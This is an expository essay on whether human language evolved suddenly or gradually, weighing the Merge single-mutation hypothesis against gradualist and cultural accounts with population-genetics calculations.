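# Language as a threshold in human cognitive evolution

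## What it would mean for language to be a threshold

Human language lets people combine a finite stock of words into an unlimited number of sentences, and understand sentences they have never heard before. Every known human population has language. In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) note how alike today's languages, of which there are about 7,000, are in how they organise sounds, sentences and meanings.

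Researchers have found nothing with the same open-ended structure in any other living species, although the gap looks narrower than it once did. Many animals combine calls. The Japanese tit, a small songbird, has one call that warns of danger and another that brings flock members closer, and it joins the two when it recruits others to mob a predator. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, identified four call combinations in wild bonobos whose meanings they trace to the individual calls. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, points out that the study gives no general rule covering all four, so bonobos may store a separate meaning for each. *Third-order self-embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* describes sound patterns nested inside similar patterns, and Cockerill (2026), in *Primate Communication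 May Follow Grammar Patterns Once Thought Uniquely Human*, writes that evidence for such nesting in primates is growing. However, nesting in the sounds does not show that the meanings are nested too. Nobody has documented an animal that combines a fixed set of calls into ever longer messages, each with a new meaning.

All humans have the capacity for language, and our closest relatives, as far as anyone can tell, do not. Humans are also the only species with cities, science and written history. Whether these facts make language the threshold that our ancestors crossed depends a good deal on what "language" and "threshold" mean.

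### What is in a sentence

The sentence *Emma saw the pirate with binoculars*, from Palazzolo's *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (2025), shows most of what needs explaining.

The sentence consists of words, which are learned pairings of a sound (or manual sign) with a meaning. Syntax is the set of rules for combining words into phrases and sentences whose meaning depends on their structure. *The pirate saw Emma with binoculars* has the same words but describes a different event.

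Order is only part of syntax. The original sentence has two readings, and brackets show where they differ:

- (Emma ((saw the pirate) with binoculars)): Emma is looking through the binoculars.
- (Emma (saw (the pirate with binoculars))): the pirate has the binoculars.

The words and their order are the same in both cases, but the words are grouped differently. Linguists call this grouping of words into phrases inside larger phrases hierarchical structure. A flat string can't represent it, because it records only the words and their order.

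Recursion means applying a rule to its own output. One English rule puts a sentence after words like *Tom thinks that* to make another sentence: *Tom thinks that Emma saw the pirate with binoculars*. Since the result is a sentence, the rule can apply again: *Ana doubts that Tom thinks that Emma saw the pirate with binoculars*. With ten such openings, one layer gives 10 sentences, two layers give 100 and six layers give a million, all from one original sentence. Klinedinst points out that, because memory is finite, every speaker has a longest chain they have ever met. A sentence with one more layer is new to them, yet they can work out what it means, so they cannot be recalling it from a list.

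Nobody can follow fifty layers in practice. Linguists who call language unbounded mean that the rule sets no limit, and that the limits come from memory and attention. Palazzolo objects that this can bias comparisons with animals, because researchers end up comparing what humans could do in principle with what animals do in practice.

An expression is compositional when its meaning comes from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. A listener who hears *Emma saw the blick with binoculars*, where *blick* is a newly coined word, knows that Emma saw a blick without knowing what a blick is. In a weak form of compositionality, the whole means no more than its parts would mean separately. The tit's combined call might be of this kind, meaning only "danger" and "come here". The sentence about Emma means more than its separate words, because a list of them would not tell the listener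 who saw what.

A sentence stripped of most of its syntax might look like *Emma pirate see binoculars*. Many researchers suppose that human ancestors once communicated in roughly this way, with words or signals but without full syntax. They call this hypothetical system a protolanguage, though nobody has observed an ancestral one. It would have been useful, because a listener who knew that Emma owned binoculars could guess the rest. Apes trained to use symbols get about this far. *Utterance evolution* gives the example "Kanzi ball", in which the bonobo Kanzi refers to himself and an object he wants.

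### Three claims in one word

When people describe language as a threshold, they may be making any of three claims.

Calling language a threshold can be a claim about its history, its form or its consequences. The historical claim is that language had a sudden origin, with the decisive ability arising in one or very few genetic steps. The claim about form is that unbounded recursion may be a property that a system either has or lacks. The claim about consequences is that the ability reached a tipping point, a level at which a small further rise produces a large rise in its effects.

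A small, smooth change in a cause can produce a very large change in its effect. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to a book on artificial intelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates this with nuclear fission. In a lump of uranium, each neutron leads on average to some number of new neutrons, and adding uranium raises that number smoothly. If a reaction starts with a thousand neutrons and the number is 0.99, the reaction has died out after a thousand rounds. If the number is 1.01, there are about 21 million neutrons by then, although the number is only 2% higher and the physics of each collision is the same.

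Knowledge could behave similarly. If each person who knows how to make a certain tool passes the skill on to slightly fewer than one person on average, the skill disappears, but if the average is slightly more than one, it spreads. Language might have gradually raised that average above one. This tipping point would not require a sudden origin or an all-or-none property. Simulations give the idea some support. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* models how brains and social learning evolve together. In populations that started out learning mostly from each other, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than about 85% accurate. In populations that started out learning mostly alone, which the modellers consider more realistic, copying had to be nearly 100% accurate. They add that their assumptions may exaggerate the effect.

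A change with a sudden origin can still be a matter of degree and have only a modest effect on daily life. For example, a single genetic mutation might let its carriers hold six words in mind instead of five.

Most of the confusion arises from the all-or-none property. Noam Chomsky's later theory derives hierarchical structure from one operation, Merge, which takes two linguistic objects and forms the set containing both. Robert Berwick and Chomsky have argued that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield", and that Merge therefore probably came from one small rewiring of the brain. Martins and Boeckx (2019) reply in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* that a single step in a formal description need not be a single step in biology. By the same reasoning, they say, counting and walking on two legs would each need a single mutation, since it is hard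 to picture half-counting or half-bipedalism. Berwick and Chomsky (2019) respond in *All or nothing* that Merge cannot be split into stages, but they agree that the evolution of language as a whole must have taken many steps.

Martins and Boeckx seem to be right on the narrow logical point that an all-or-none property can have a gradual origin. Many small genetic changes to memory, attention and the control of sequences could have built up before the last of them made recursion possible. The effects would not have to be abrupt either, since people might have had the recursive rule for thousands of years and rarely used more than one layer of it. A single mutation could still have produced recursion, but that claim needs its own evidence.

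### The capacity, the languages and their use

"Language" is ambiguous too. It can mean the capacity that babies inherit or a particular language they learn, such as English or Japanese. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, note that a normal child from England who grew up in northern Alaska would readily learn Eskimo-Aleut. They take this uniformity across populations as a sign that the capacity has not changed in any major way since it emerged. But the capacity does not produce a language unaided. Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025), in *What enables human language?*, stress that no infant develops a fully structured language in isolation. They distinguish the years in which a person learns a language, the generations over which a community changes it, and the much longer periods over which the genes behind the capacity evolve.

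So the capacity for language and the first languages may have appeared at different times, possibly far apart. The capacity could have appeared abruptly, and the first languages could then have taken many generations to acquire their grammar. Or the capacity could be old and slowly assembled, and languages could have developed quickly once enough people were talking to each other. Miyagawa and colleagues set a latest date for the capacity but say that current evidence does not show when language itself appeared.

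Researchers also disagree about what language is for. Most people would say it is for communication. Bolhuis and colleagues think of it as a computational system in the brain that builds structured expressions, mainly for use in thought. On this view, speech and sign express what the system has already built, a process called externalization. For example, someone might think *Emma saw the pirate with binoculars*, work out that the pirate could also have seen Emma, and say nothing. Arnon and colleagues give much more weight to the social side of language. They point out that apes trained to sign use their signs for little except requests, whereas humans have a strong urge to tell each other things even when they want nothing in return.

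Whether language first served thought or communication affects the argument about how suddenly it appeared. If language first helped people to think, a single person with a lucky mutation could have benefited alone. A new way of talking is of little use if nobody else understands it, so the communication view fits better with small changes that neighbours could still follow. Private and public language may also have arisen at different times. Miyagawa and colleagues discuss a proposal by the linguist Riny Huybregts that the capacity for language was at first purely internal and that people began to externalize it only later.

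### Where language might fall in time

| Event | Approximate date (years ago) |
| --- | --- |
| Human lineage splits from that of chimpanzees and bonobos | 6 million |
| *Homo erectus* appears | 2 million |
| Lineage of *Homo sapiens* splits from that of Neanderthals and Denisovans | 800,000–550,000 |
| Early *Homo sapiens* | 300,000–200,000 |
| First deep population split within *Homo sapiens* | 135,000 |
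| First routine symbolic objects | 100,000 |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. According to *On the Evolving Biology of Language*, *Homo erectus* had a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres, while the earlier *Australopithecus afarensis* had one of about 430, close to the size of a chimpanzee's.

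The date of the split from the Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct groups of humans, is the least settled. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* cites genetic evidence for a last common ancestor between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago, and describes Moroccan fossils, about 773,000 years old, that offer clues to what that ancestor was like. *Hypothesis: A modern human range expansion* uses an older range, 825,000 to 694,000 years ago, with interbreeding long afterwards.

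The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, but Miyagawa and colleagues treat the species as anatomically distinct by about 230,000 years ago. They use genome studies of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa to date the population split. The symbolic objects include pierced shell beads and, somewhat later, engraved plaques from Blombos Cave in South Africa.

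Researchers would place language at quite different points in this table, and their views fall into three main accounts:

- Sudden: a small genetic change gave *Homo sapiens* the core of syntax in one step, and the rest of the machinery was already there.
- Gradual: evolution assembled the ability through many steps, each useful in itself, some of them perhaps long before our species.
- Cultural: biology made people ready to learn and communicate, and grammar then grew as each generation learned from the one before.

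The last two overlap a good deal. In Scientific American's *The Cultural Origins of Language*, the neuroscientist Michael Arbib describes many switches instead of one, and advocates of the cultural account mostly agree with him about the biology.

The proposed dates differ widely. Palazzolo reports that supporters of the Merge hypothesis favour a date around 80,000 years ago. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that recognisably modern language existed by about half a million years ago, in the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans. If they are right, no mutation unique to *Homo sapiens* can have created it. Arnon and colleagues think it plausible that the underlying abilities are hundreds of thousands of years old, perhaps millions.

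This wide disagreement can persist because language leaves no direct fossil. Sounds and gestures vanish, the tongue and the brain decay, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. The surviving evidence is indirect, and Bolhuis and colleagues describe its weaknesses. Throat bones may show that a species could make speech sounds, but not that it combined them into sentences, and deaf signers have full language without speech. The size and outer shape of fossil brains have not proved informative. Neanderthals had the modern version of FOXP2, a gene that causes speech problems when it malfunctions, but language needs many other genes too. People can learn to make stone tools by imitation, so the tools don't prove that their makers had language.

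The remaining evidence is symbolic objects, which Bolhuis and colleagues consider the best available proxy for language. Their presence is stronger evidence for language than their absence is against it, because a group could have talked for fifty thousand years before anyone pierced a shell, and a sentence like *Emma saw the pirate*, spoken 150,000 years ago, would have left no physical trace.

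## The case for a sudden origin

The best-known argument for a sudden origin starts from the grammar of living languages, because sentences leave no fossils. In *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky (2016) argue that far less had to evolve than linguists once believed. In 1957 Chomsky used 26 detailed rules to describe just a fragment of English, and it was hard to see how anything so intricate could have evolved. Linguists have since replaced many such rules with a few general principles, and Berwick and Chomsky think that a single operation, Merge, builds all the hierarchical structure that syntax needs.

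Berwick and Chomsky propose that some time before 80,000 years ago, a minor biological change gave a few people in a small East African group the ability to carry out Merge. This improved their planning and reasoning, so they had more surviving children and the ability spread through the group. In their account, people connected this inner system to speech and sign only later. The concepts that Merge combines must already have existed, and Berwick and Chomsky say that these developed "in some completely unknown way". Their claim of a sudden origin therefore covers only Merge and leaves the origin of words open.

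### Building sentences with Merge

Linguists write the set that Merge forms from two objects, X and Y, as {X, Y}. Each object can be a word or something that Merge has already built. To get *bought the book*, it applies twice:

1. Merge(the, book) = {the, book}
2. Merge(bought, {the, book}) = {bought, {the, book}}

The braces show which words belong together but not their order, since {the, book} and {book, the} are the same set. On this theory, words acquire an order only during externalization. English speakers put the verb before its object and Japanese speakers put it after, but the underlying set has the same form.

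Berwick and Chomsky support this with the sentence *Instinctively birds that fly swim*. *Instinctively* is fewer words away from *fly* than from *swim*, yet English speakers understand that the birds swim instinctively, because *fly* is one level further down, inside the phrase *birds that fly*. The example shows convincingly that grouping can override distance in words, but more evidence is needed to show that order plays no part in syntax.

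In the derivation of *bought the book*, each step joined two separate objects. Linguists call this external Merge. Nothing in the definition stops Merge from combining an object with a part of itself, and this is internal Merge. The sentence *Guess what Emma bought* needs both:

1. External: Merge(bought, what) = {bought, what}
2. External: Merge(Emma, {bought, what}) = {Emma, {bought, what}}
3. Internal: Merge(what, {Emma, {bought, what}}) = {what, {Emma, {bought, what}}}
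4. External: Merge(guess, {what, {Emma, {bought, what}}}) = {guess, {what, {Emma, {bought, what}}}}

After step 3 there are two copies of *what*, and the meaning depends on both. The inner copy marks the thing Emma bought, as *the book* does in *Emma bought the book*. The outer copy turns the expression into a question, roughly "for which thing x did Emma buy x?" English speakers pronounce only the outer copy, so they hear the word in one place but interpret it in both. Linguists call this displacement. Older grammars needed extra mechanisms to handle it, but Bolhuis and colleagues, who derive *what boys eat* in the same way, point out that Merge produces it without them.

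The theory's main attraction is that one very simple operation gives grouping, sentences of unlimited length and displacement. Bolhuis and colleagues go further and propose that Merge, together with a general pressure towards efficient computation, accounts for much of human syntax. They call this the Strong Minimalist Thesis and say it is far from established. Cedric Boeckx, a linguist who reviewed the book for the magazine Inference (2017), objects that his colleagues could list many properties specific to language that do not seem to reduce to Merge. The length of that list matters because, as Berwick and Chomsky (2010) acknowledge in *The Biolinguistic Program*, whatever Merge and efficient computation leave unexplained must have come from some other evolutionary process.

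### Why thought would come first

Berwick and Chomsky's account depends on Merge having helped its first carrier. That person had nobody to talk to in the new way, so Merge would have to have aided thought before it aided communication. The review essay *In the beginning* (2017) points out that if language is primarily an instrument of thought, it belongs to the individual and not to the group.

Berwick and Chomsky's most interesting evidence is displacement, in which a word is pronounced in one position but also interpreted in another. In *What did she eat?*, for example, *what* is also understood as the object of *eat*. Leaving out this inner *what* gives the speaker less to pronounce, but the listener must then work out where it belongs. This is difficult in long sentences, as programmers who write parsing software know. We might expect a system designed for clear communication to keep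 both copies. Berwick and Chomsky report that languages everywhere drop one, with minor exceptions, and infer that language evolved for internal thought and was only later externalized.

This does not obviously follow. Dropping a copy saves effort in speaking, and speaking is already externalization. A system of communication has to suit speakers as well as listeners, so a compromise that favours speakers is compatible with either origin. Berwick and Chomsky also warn that inferring a trait's purpose from its present form is risky. Bones, their example, hold the body up but also store calcium and make blood cells. The same caution applies to grammar, and to their remark that people use language mostly to talk to themselves.

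Berwick and Chomsky offer two further arguments. The first is that sign languages and spoken languages have very similar structure, and children learn both in the same stages, which suggests that syntax does not depend on the mouth or the ear. This is good evidence that language is more than speech, though a system for communicating could also work through more than one channel. For the second argument, they cite a survey by Szabolcs Számadó and Eörs Szathmáry of eleven proposals about what language was first for, including gossip, hunting, courtship and song. Most of these do not explain why simpler signals, like those of other animals, would not have been enough. The proposal that language began as a mental tool avoids this problem, because such signals could not be used for planning. But it assumes that Merge improved thinking enough to matter for survival before anyone spoke, and how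 far thought depends on language is in dispute.

### From one operation to one mutation

Even if Merge helped a lone thinker, it could have evolved over many generations. Berwick and Chomsky give three reasons for preferring a single step. Their critics mostly discuss one of these, the "no half-Merge" argument, that a system either can apply Merge to its own output or can't, with no stage in between. The biologist Richard Dawkins has endorsed the same reasoning, calling recursion "an all or nothing software trick".

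In their earlier chapter, Berwick and Chomsky use this reasoning against protolanguage too. Ancestors who could produce sentences of up to seven words would have needed the same recursive procedure to reach sentences of unlimited length as ancestors who had no sentences at all, so Berwick and Chomsky see no reason to assume that the seven-word stage existed. They are right that the last step required recursion, but a seven-word system could have been useful in its own right, and people who already had words and some way of showing who did what to whom would have had much more to gain from recursion.

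Berwick and Chomsky's biological argument is that small genetic changes sometimes have large effects. Some sticklebacks, a kind of small fish, have spines on the pelvis and others do not, a difference that goes back to a mutation in one genetic switch about 10,000 years ago. For language, Berwick and Chomsky suggest a slight rewiring of the brain. In human adults, bundles of nerve fibres form a complete ring between regions that may store words and Broca's area, at the front of the brain, which is active in processing syntax. The fibres leading to Broca's area are immature in newborns and start working at about the age of two or three, when children's grammar is developing quickly. In macaque monkeys, two of the corresponding bundles come close together but do not meet. A small change in how fibres grow might have closed that gap.

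In their reply to Boeckx in Inference's *The Siege of Paris*, Berwick and Chomsky add an example from electronics. A shift register is a row of memory cells that passes each item along to the next cell, so it can handle sequences. Adding some wiring and a few logic gates lets items move backwards too, which turns the circuit into a push-down stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first one out. A stack can keep track of phrases inside phrases, so a modest change in wiring can produce a new kind of computation. Berwick and Chomsky call the example entirely notional, however, and say that nobody knows whether the brain contains shift registers.

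The evidence on the brain is only suggestive. Fibres that mature when children learn grammar might be necessary for syntax without being what makes Merge possible. As Boeckx wrote in Inference, knowing where to look in the brain does not explain how that part works. More recent work has not explained this either. In *Encoding Syntactic Objects and Merge Operations in Function Spaces*, Marcolli and Berwick (2025) prove that if the brain represents words as waves, circuits that combine the waves could in theory reproduce everything Merge builds, but they stress that the brain need not work this way. They also say that experiments that study Merge directly are hard to devise, because observable language has already passed through the systems for meaning and speech. Hauser, who has written papers with both Berwick and Chomsky and is sympathetic to their book, doubts that its evolutionary ideas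 can be tested at all.

The remaining reason is the short time available. Berwick and Chomsky placed the origin of Merge between the first anatomically modern humans, about 200,000 years ago, and the last major migration out of Africa, about 60,000 years ago. Because they think symbolic objects show that people had language by 80,000 years ago, they allow about 130,000 years, or 5,000 to 6,000 generations, which they say is not "overnight". In their view, the decisive change was a single step but could have taken many generations to spread. Planer (2017), in *How language couldn’t have evolved*, argues that they fall far short of explaining how language could have arisen so fast, and prefers a scenario in which the mechanisms behind language evolved together.

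Berwick and Chomsky have since moved the origin, in *Inference*, to between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, because the San of southern Africa, who separated genetically from other populations so early, have the same capacity for language as everyone else. The new date makes the case harder to check against archaeology. If Merge is at least 200,000 years old, it came some 100,000 years before the first routine symbolic objects, so those objects can no longer be used to date it. A long delay before externalization could explain the gap, but then Merge would have left no visible sign for most of that time.

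### Could Merge have come in two steps?

Martins and Boeckx accept, at least for the sake of argument, that nobody can have half of recursion. They object that one formal step need not be one biological step. Their objection relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what an information-processing system computes, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. One word, "addition", describes what a pocket calculator computes, but the procedure has several stages and the circuit has many transistors. Set formation likewise describes what the language system computes without specifying how many neurons, genes or mutations it needs. Martins and Boeckx add that they know of no case in which a single mutation produced a new behaviour.

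They also argue that Merge may be less simple than it looks, even as a formal operation. Their argument uses the hierarchy of formal languages, which Chomsky introduced in the 1950s. A formal language is a set of strings, and a grammar for it is a list of rules for rewriting one string as another. For example, the rule "VerbPhrase → Verb Determiner Noun" leads to strings like *bought the book*. The hierarchy sorts grammars by the kinds of rule they allow, and each type of grammar corresponds to a type of machine that can recognise its strings.

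| Type | Grammar | Machine | Memory | Example of a pattern it can handle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Regular | Finite-state | A fixed number of states | ab, abab, ababab… |
| 2 | Context-free | Pushdown | A stack without a size limit | ab, aabb, aaabbb… |
| 1 | Context-sensitive | Linear bounded | Workspace in proportion to the string | abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc… |
| 0 | Unrestricted | Turing machine | Unlimited workspace | Any pattern that a program can list |

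Each type includes the ones above it in the table. A finite-state machine can check that *a* and *b* alternate, because it only has to track which letter came last. It can't check that a run of *a*'s of any length is followed by an equal number of *b*'s, because the count may exceed its number of states. A pushdown machine can do this by putting a token on its stack for every *a* and taking one off for every *b*.

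Sentences contain similar patterns. In *the cat the dog chased escaped*, the pair *dog–chased* sits inside the pair *cat–escaped*, which linguists call a nested dependency. A stack handles nesting well. *Cat* goes on first, then *dog*, so *dog* is on top when *chased* arrives. Swiss German has sentences in which the pairs cross. The words for "we helped Hans paint the house" come in the order *we Hans the house helped paint*. *Helped* goes with *Hans*, but *the house* is on top of the stack. Handling any number of crossing pairs requires a grammar somewhat more powerful than a context-free one. Linguists call this level mildly context-sensitive, and it lies between types 2 and 1.

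Martins and Boeckx connect nested dependencies with external Merge and crossing ones with internal Merge. As far as they know, communication in other species stays within the finite-state level. External Merge could therefore have come first and taken our ancestors beyond that level, with internal Merge following thousands of years later. Perhaps only one of the two changes was unique to modern humans. They offer this scenario to show that even someone who infers evolutionary history from formal properties, as Berwick and Chomsky do, can conclude that language evolved in more than one step, and they do not claim that it happened this way.

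### The reply

Berwick and Chomsky answer that the Chomsky hierarchy is irrelevant to Merge. All the grammars in the hierarchy produce ordered strings, while Merge produces unordered sets, so Merge-based grammars do not appear anywhere in it.

They also deny that the two kinds of Merge match the two kinds of dependency. The question *Where are you going?* has the structure {where, {are, {you, {are, {going, where}}}}}. Internal Merge has moved both *are* and *where* to the front, and the links between the copies are nested, not crossed. So some of the simplest nested sentences use internal Merge. And they reject the idea that external Merge is the easier operation, because it requires a speaker to search the whole vocabulary and everything built so far for something to add, whereas internal Merge only requires searching one existing object.

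Their last argument is that a single-step origin is simpler. Plain Merge forms a set from two objects. External Merge adds the condition that the objects are distinct, and Internal Merge adds the condition that one is part of the other. If these restricted versions evolved first, both conditions would still have had to disappear to produce plain Merge, so the two-step proposal would contain the original theory plus extra steps.

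The example of *Where are you going?* seriously undermines the particular sequence that Martins and Boeckx suggest, but the claim that the Chomsky hierarchy is irrelevant seems too strong. Brains produce and understand sentences one word at a time, which takes the kind of memory the hierarchy describes. In Berwick and Chomsky's own example of slight rewiring, a circuit gains a push-down stack, which is the memory needed for context-free but not regular grammars. Even if the hierarchy doesn't help define Merge, it may still be a reasonable guide to what a brain needed before it could use Merge.

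The argument from simplicity has a similar weakness. Dropping a condition makes a definition shorter, but it need not correspond to a separate event in the brain. A population with both kinds of Merge can already build everything that plain Merge builds, so it is unclear what further change would have to evolve.

The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Martins and Boeckx do not dispute that Merge is the core of syntax and amounts to set formation. Berwick and Chomsky concede that the formal complexity of an operation need not match the number of evolutionary steps behind it, and say they never thought otherwise. They also agree that many steps came before Merge, and that a full theory must explain how the brain carries it out. Their remaining argument for a sudden origin is a preference for the simplest hypothesis until someone finds evidence for a more complicated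 one. That is a reasonable way to choose a working hypothesis, but it is much weaker than saying that no other history was possible.

### The odds of one large mutation

Berwick and Chomsky use population genetics to emphasise how much luck a new mutation needs. Even if its first carrier can expect 10% more children than other people, the mutation has about a one in three chance (0.33) of disappearing in the first generation, compared with 0.37 for a mutation with no advantage. They take this as a reason to doubt that evolution always works through tiny improvements.

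de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, worked out what follows for Merge. Boeckx is one of the colleagues. For their calculation they granted that Merge came from one mutation, that one copy of the gene was enough, and that it helped its carriers to think whether or not anyone else had it. They then separated two questions: how likely is a mutation of a given size to spread to everyone, and how likely is it to occur in the first place?

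The size of a mutation here means its selection coefficient, s. If other people have two surviving children on average, carriers of a mutation with s = 0.1 have 2.2 and carriers of one with s = 1 have four. Fixation is the point at which everyone carries the mutation. In a population of N people, its probability is approximately

P(fixation) = (1 − e^(−4N·p₀·s/(2+s))) / (1 − e^(−4N·s/(2+s)))

where p₀ is the mutation's initial share of all copies of the gene. Everyone has two copies, so a single new mutation has p₀ = 1/(2N). Then N cancels out of the top line, which becomes 1 − e^(−2s/(2+s)). With N = 1,500 and an advantage of a few per cent or more, the bottom line is almost exactly 1. The result is about 0.49 for s = 1 and 0.09 for s = 0.1.

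A mutation that doubles the number of surviving children has nearly an even chance of fixation, meaning that it spreads to the whole population, and de Boer and colleagues find that it would spread fast enough. This part of the calculation favors the single-mutation theory, but only because of the assumption that language was first used for thought. A mutation that is useless until other people share it starts out with no advantage, so in a population of 1,500 its chance of fixation is close to 1 in 3,000.

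The difficulty is getting such a mutation at all. de Boer and colleagues use a result by the geneticist H. Allen Orr. If a species is already well adapted, only a few possible mutations will improve it, and under fairly general assumptions the sizes of these improvements follow an exponential distribution:

p(s) = α·e^(−αs)

The average improvement is 1/α, and the chance that an improvement is at least s is e^(−αs). With α = 30, the average is about 3%, and large improvements quickly become very rare.

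| Advantage (s) | Chance of fixation for one new mutation | Chance that a beneficial mutation is at least this large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.49 | 9 in 10^14 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Ten gains of 0.1 would take far fewer mutations than one gain of 1. On the figures in the table, roughly one beneficial mutation in 200 has an advantage of at least 0.1 and also reaches fixation, so ten of them would take about 2,000 beneficial mutations. A single gain of 1 or more would take about 20 trillion. Multiplying the probabilities of the ten small gains would understate their chance of accumulating, because the successes don't have to come in a row. When a useful mutation dies out, a similar one can turn up later, and those that have spread stay in the population.

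De Boer and colleagues ran a simulation to see what a typical history would look like. They drew improvements at random, weighted by their chance of occurring and spreading, and added them up until the total gain passed 1. They set α at 30 and N at 1,500, about the size of a language group among modern hunter-gatherers. No realistic run passed 1 in a single step. The average step implied by their formulas is about 0.065, so it takes around 15 steps, but almost every run included at least one step between 0.1 and 0.4. The most likely history on this model has a moderate number of steps, a few of them quite large.

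This fits surprisingly well with some of what Berwick and Chomsky say. They also cite Orr's finding that the first step in an adaptation is often the largest, which supports a large first step but not one that completes the adaptation. Their book also weakens the claim that there was no time for several mutations. They quote an estimate that around 700 beneficial mutations arose over roughly 200,000 years of human evolution and that 14 of them reached fixation, assuming an advantage of only 1% each. Most of the 14 may have had nothing to do with language, but the estimate allows for more than one that did.

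The model's value for α is a guess. Nobody has measured how large beneficial mutations were in early humans, so de Boer and colleagues fitted the distribution to a small set of mutations in an RNA virus. The fits gave an average improvement between 1/53 and 1/37, which they rounded up to 1/30 to avoid biasing the result against large mutations. But the result is extremely sensitive to this number. If the average improvement were 1/10, the chance of a mutation with s of at least 1 would be about 1 in 22,000, some 500 million times higher than with an average of 1/30. It is also unclear whether a mutation that rewires a brain belongs in the same distribution as changes to single letters in a virus's genes. Defenders of Merge think that it was an exceptional event, and nobody can estimate how exceptional from a curve fitted to ordinary events.

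The model also adds the gains together, so each mutation helps a little on its own. Anyone who believes Merge is all-or-none will reject this assumption. If 15 mutations are needed and the first 14 bring no benefit, natural selection won't preserve them, and the advantage of many small steps disappears. De Boer and colleagues recognise that a Merge assembled from many mutations is not Merge as Berwick and Chomsky conceive it. Still, the earlier mutations could have been useful for something else, and Berwick and Chomsky already accept that much of the machinery for language was in place before Merge. Both the additive assumption and the assumption that nothing short of Merge brought any benefit are therefore open to question.

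The total gain of 1 deserves as much scrutiny as either of these. It means that language doubled the number of surviving children, which de Boer and colleagues call modest. But Berwick and Chomsky take 0.1 as an upper limit for selection in humans. They base this on the gene variant that lets adults digest milk, one of the strongest known cases of recent selection. If Merge alone gave a gain of 0.1, the second row of the table applies. About one beneficial mutation in 20 would then be large enough, and each of those would have a chance of fixation of about 0.09 or better, so a single mutation for Merge would be quite ordinary.

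de Boer and colleagues are right that evolutionary theory gives no independent reason to prefer one mutation to several. They go too far when they say that their analysis rules out a single mutation. What it makes very unlikely is one mutation that doubled reproductive success. A mutation that completed Merge in people who already had words, good memories and something to plan, and that gave them an advantage of a few per cent, would fit comfortably within their model.

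## The case for a gradual origin

If language evolved gradually, each step must have been useful before the next one appeared. In *Natural language and natural selection*, Pinker and Bloom (1990) argue that the steps were useful, and that only natural selection could have produced something as intricate as grammar. They were replying to Chomsky and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had both suggested that language might be a by-product of other changes, such as growth in brain size.

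Pinker and Bloom's argument starts with the eye. An eye has a lens, an adjustable opening, a light-sensitive layer at the right distance and muscles that move it in step with the other eye. Almost any other arrangement of the same tissue would be blind, so an eye is extremely unlikely to appear as a side effect of something else. Natural selection can build one because it preserves small changes that improve sight. Pinker and Bloom think grammar has the same kind of design, with parts suited to turning a thought about who did what to whom into a string of sounds that a listener can decode. The verb form *had arrived*, for example, places one event before another.

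Pinker and Bloom use the same reasoning against the idea that language evolved for private thought. A solitary thinker doesn't need rules of pronunciation, and ambiguity is a drawback in a system for storing knowledge. Berwick and Chomsky would assign most of these features to externalization, the expression of thought in speech or sign. The comparison with the eye works better for language as a whole than for Merge, which only forms sets and has no intricate parts to explain.

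In *Did language evolve like the vertebrate eye?*, Botha objects that Pinker and Bloom fail to draw distinctions their argument needs. It matters whether the design belongs to the inherited capacity or to the languages people learn. The English construction in *had arrived*, for example, is useful, but speakers learn it rather than inherit it. In *Learning, Bottlenecks and Infinity*, Kirby describes a computer model in which structured languages emerge, without natural selection, among simulated learners who start with none. If repeated learning can produce good design, good design in a language is weaker evidence of selection on genes than good design in an eye.

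### Why part of a grammar is useful

Pinker and Bloom are more persuasive when they argue that incomplete grammars work. Tourists, small children and headline writers all get messages across with fragments of grammar. A listener who hears *skid crash hospital* can guess what happened. A modern grammar might well stop working if one of its principles were missing, but *Homo erectus* did not need languages that a modern linguist would recognise. Pinker and Bloom accept that many rules are all-or-none, but a child could still have one more rule than its parents. A gradualist can therefore agree that Merge has no partial form.

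Someone born with a new grammatical rule would have had few people to use it with. Pinker and Bloom answer that relatives often share a mutation, and that people can understand more than they can say. Most English speakers, for example, can follow Shakespeare without being able to write like him. If some people made useful distinctions that others could decode only with effort, selection would have favoured those who could decode them more easily.

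A harder problem is that the early steps might have brought no benefit. Pinker and Bloom cite a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan of an extreme case, a network that is useless unless all 20 of its connections have the right setting. With two possible settings per connection, mutation alone would produce all 20 correct settings in about one individual in a million (2^20), and sexual reproduction would then break up the combination.

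In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, genes fixed about half of each individual's 20 connections, and the individual learned the rest by trying different settings. An individual born with 10 correct connections has to find one combination in 1,024 (2^10), and has about a 62% chance of finding it in 1,000 tries. With 15 correct at birth, only 32 combinations remain. Each additional correct connection at birth shortens the search, so selection favours it even though the unfinished network does nothing. An all-or-none ability can therefore evolve in small steps if learning can complete it. But the simulated individuals can tell when they have found the right combination, and it is hard to say what trying settings for Merge would involve.

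Even a small advantage can spread a genetic variant through a population, given enough time. Pinker and Bloom cite a calculation by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, in which a variant that gives its carriers 1% more offspring rises from 0.1% to 99.9% of a population in a little over 4,000 generations, or about 100,000 years at 25 years per generation. That would take up most of the 5,000 to 6,000 generations that Berwick and Chomsky originally allowed, although several variants can spread at once. If language has been evolving since *Homo erectus*, there was plenty of time for such variants to spread.

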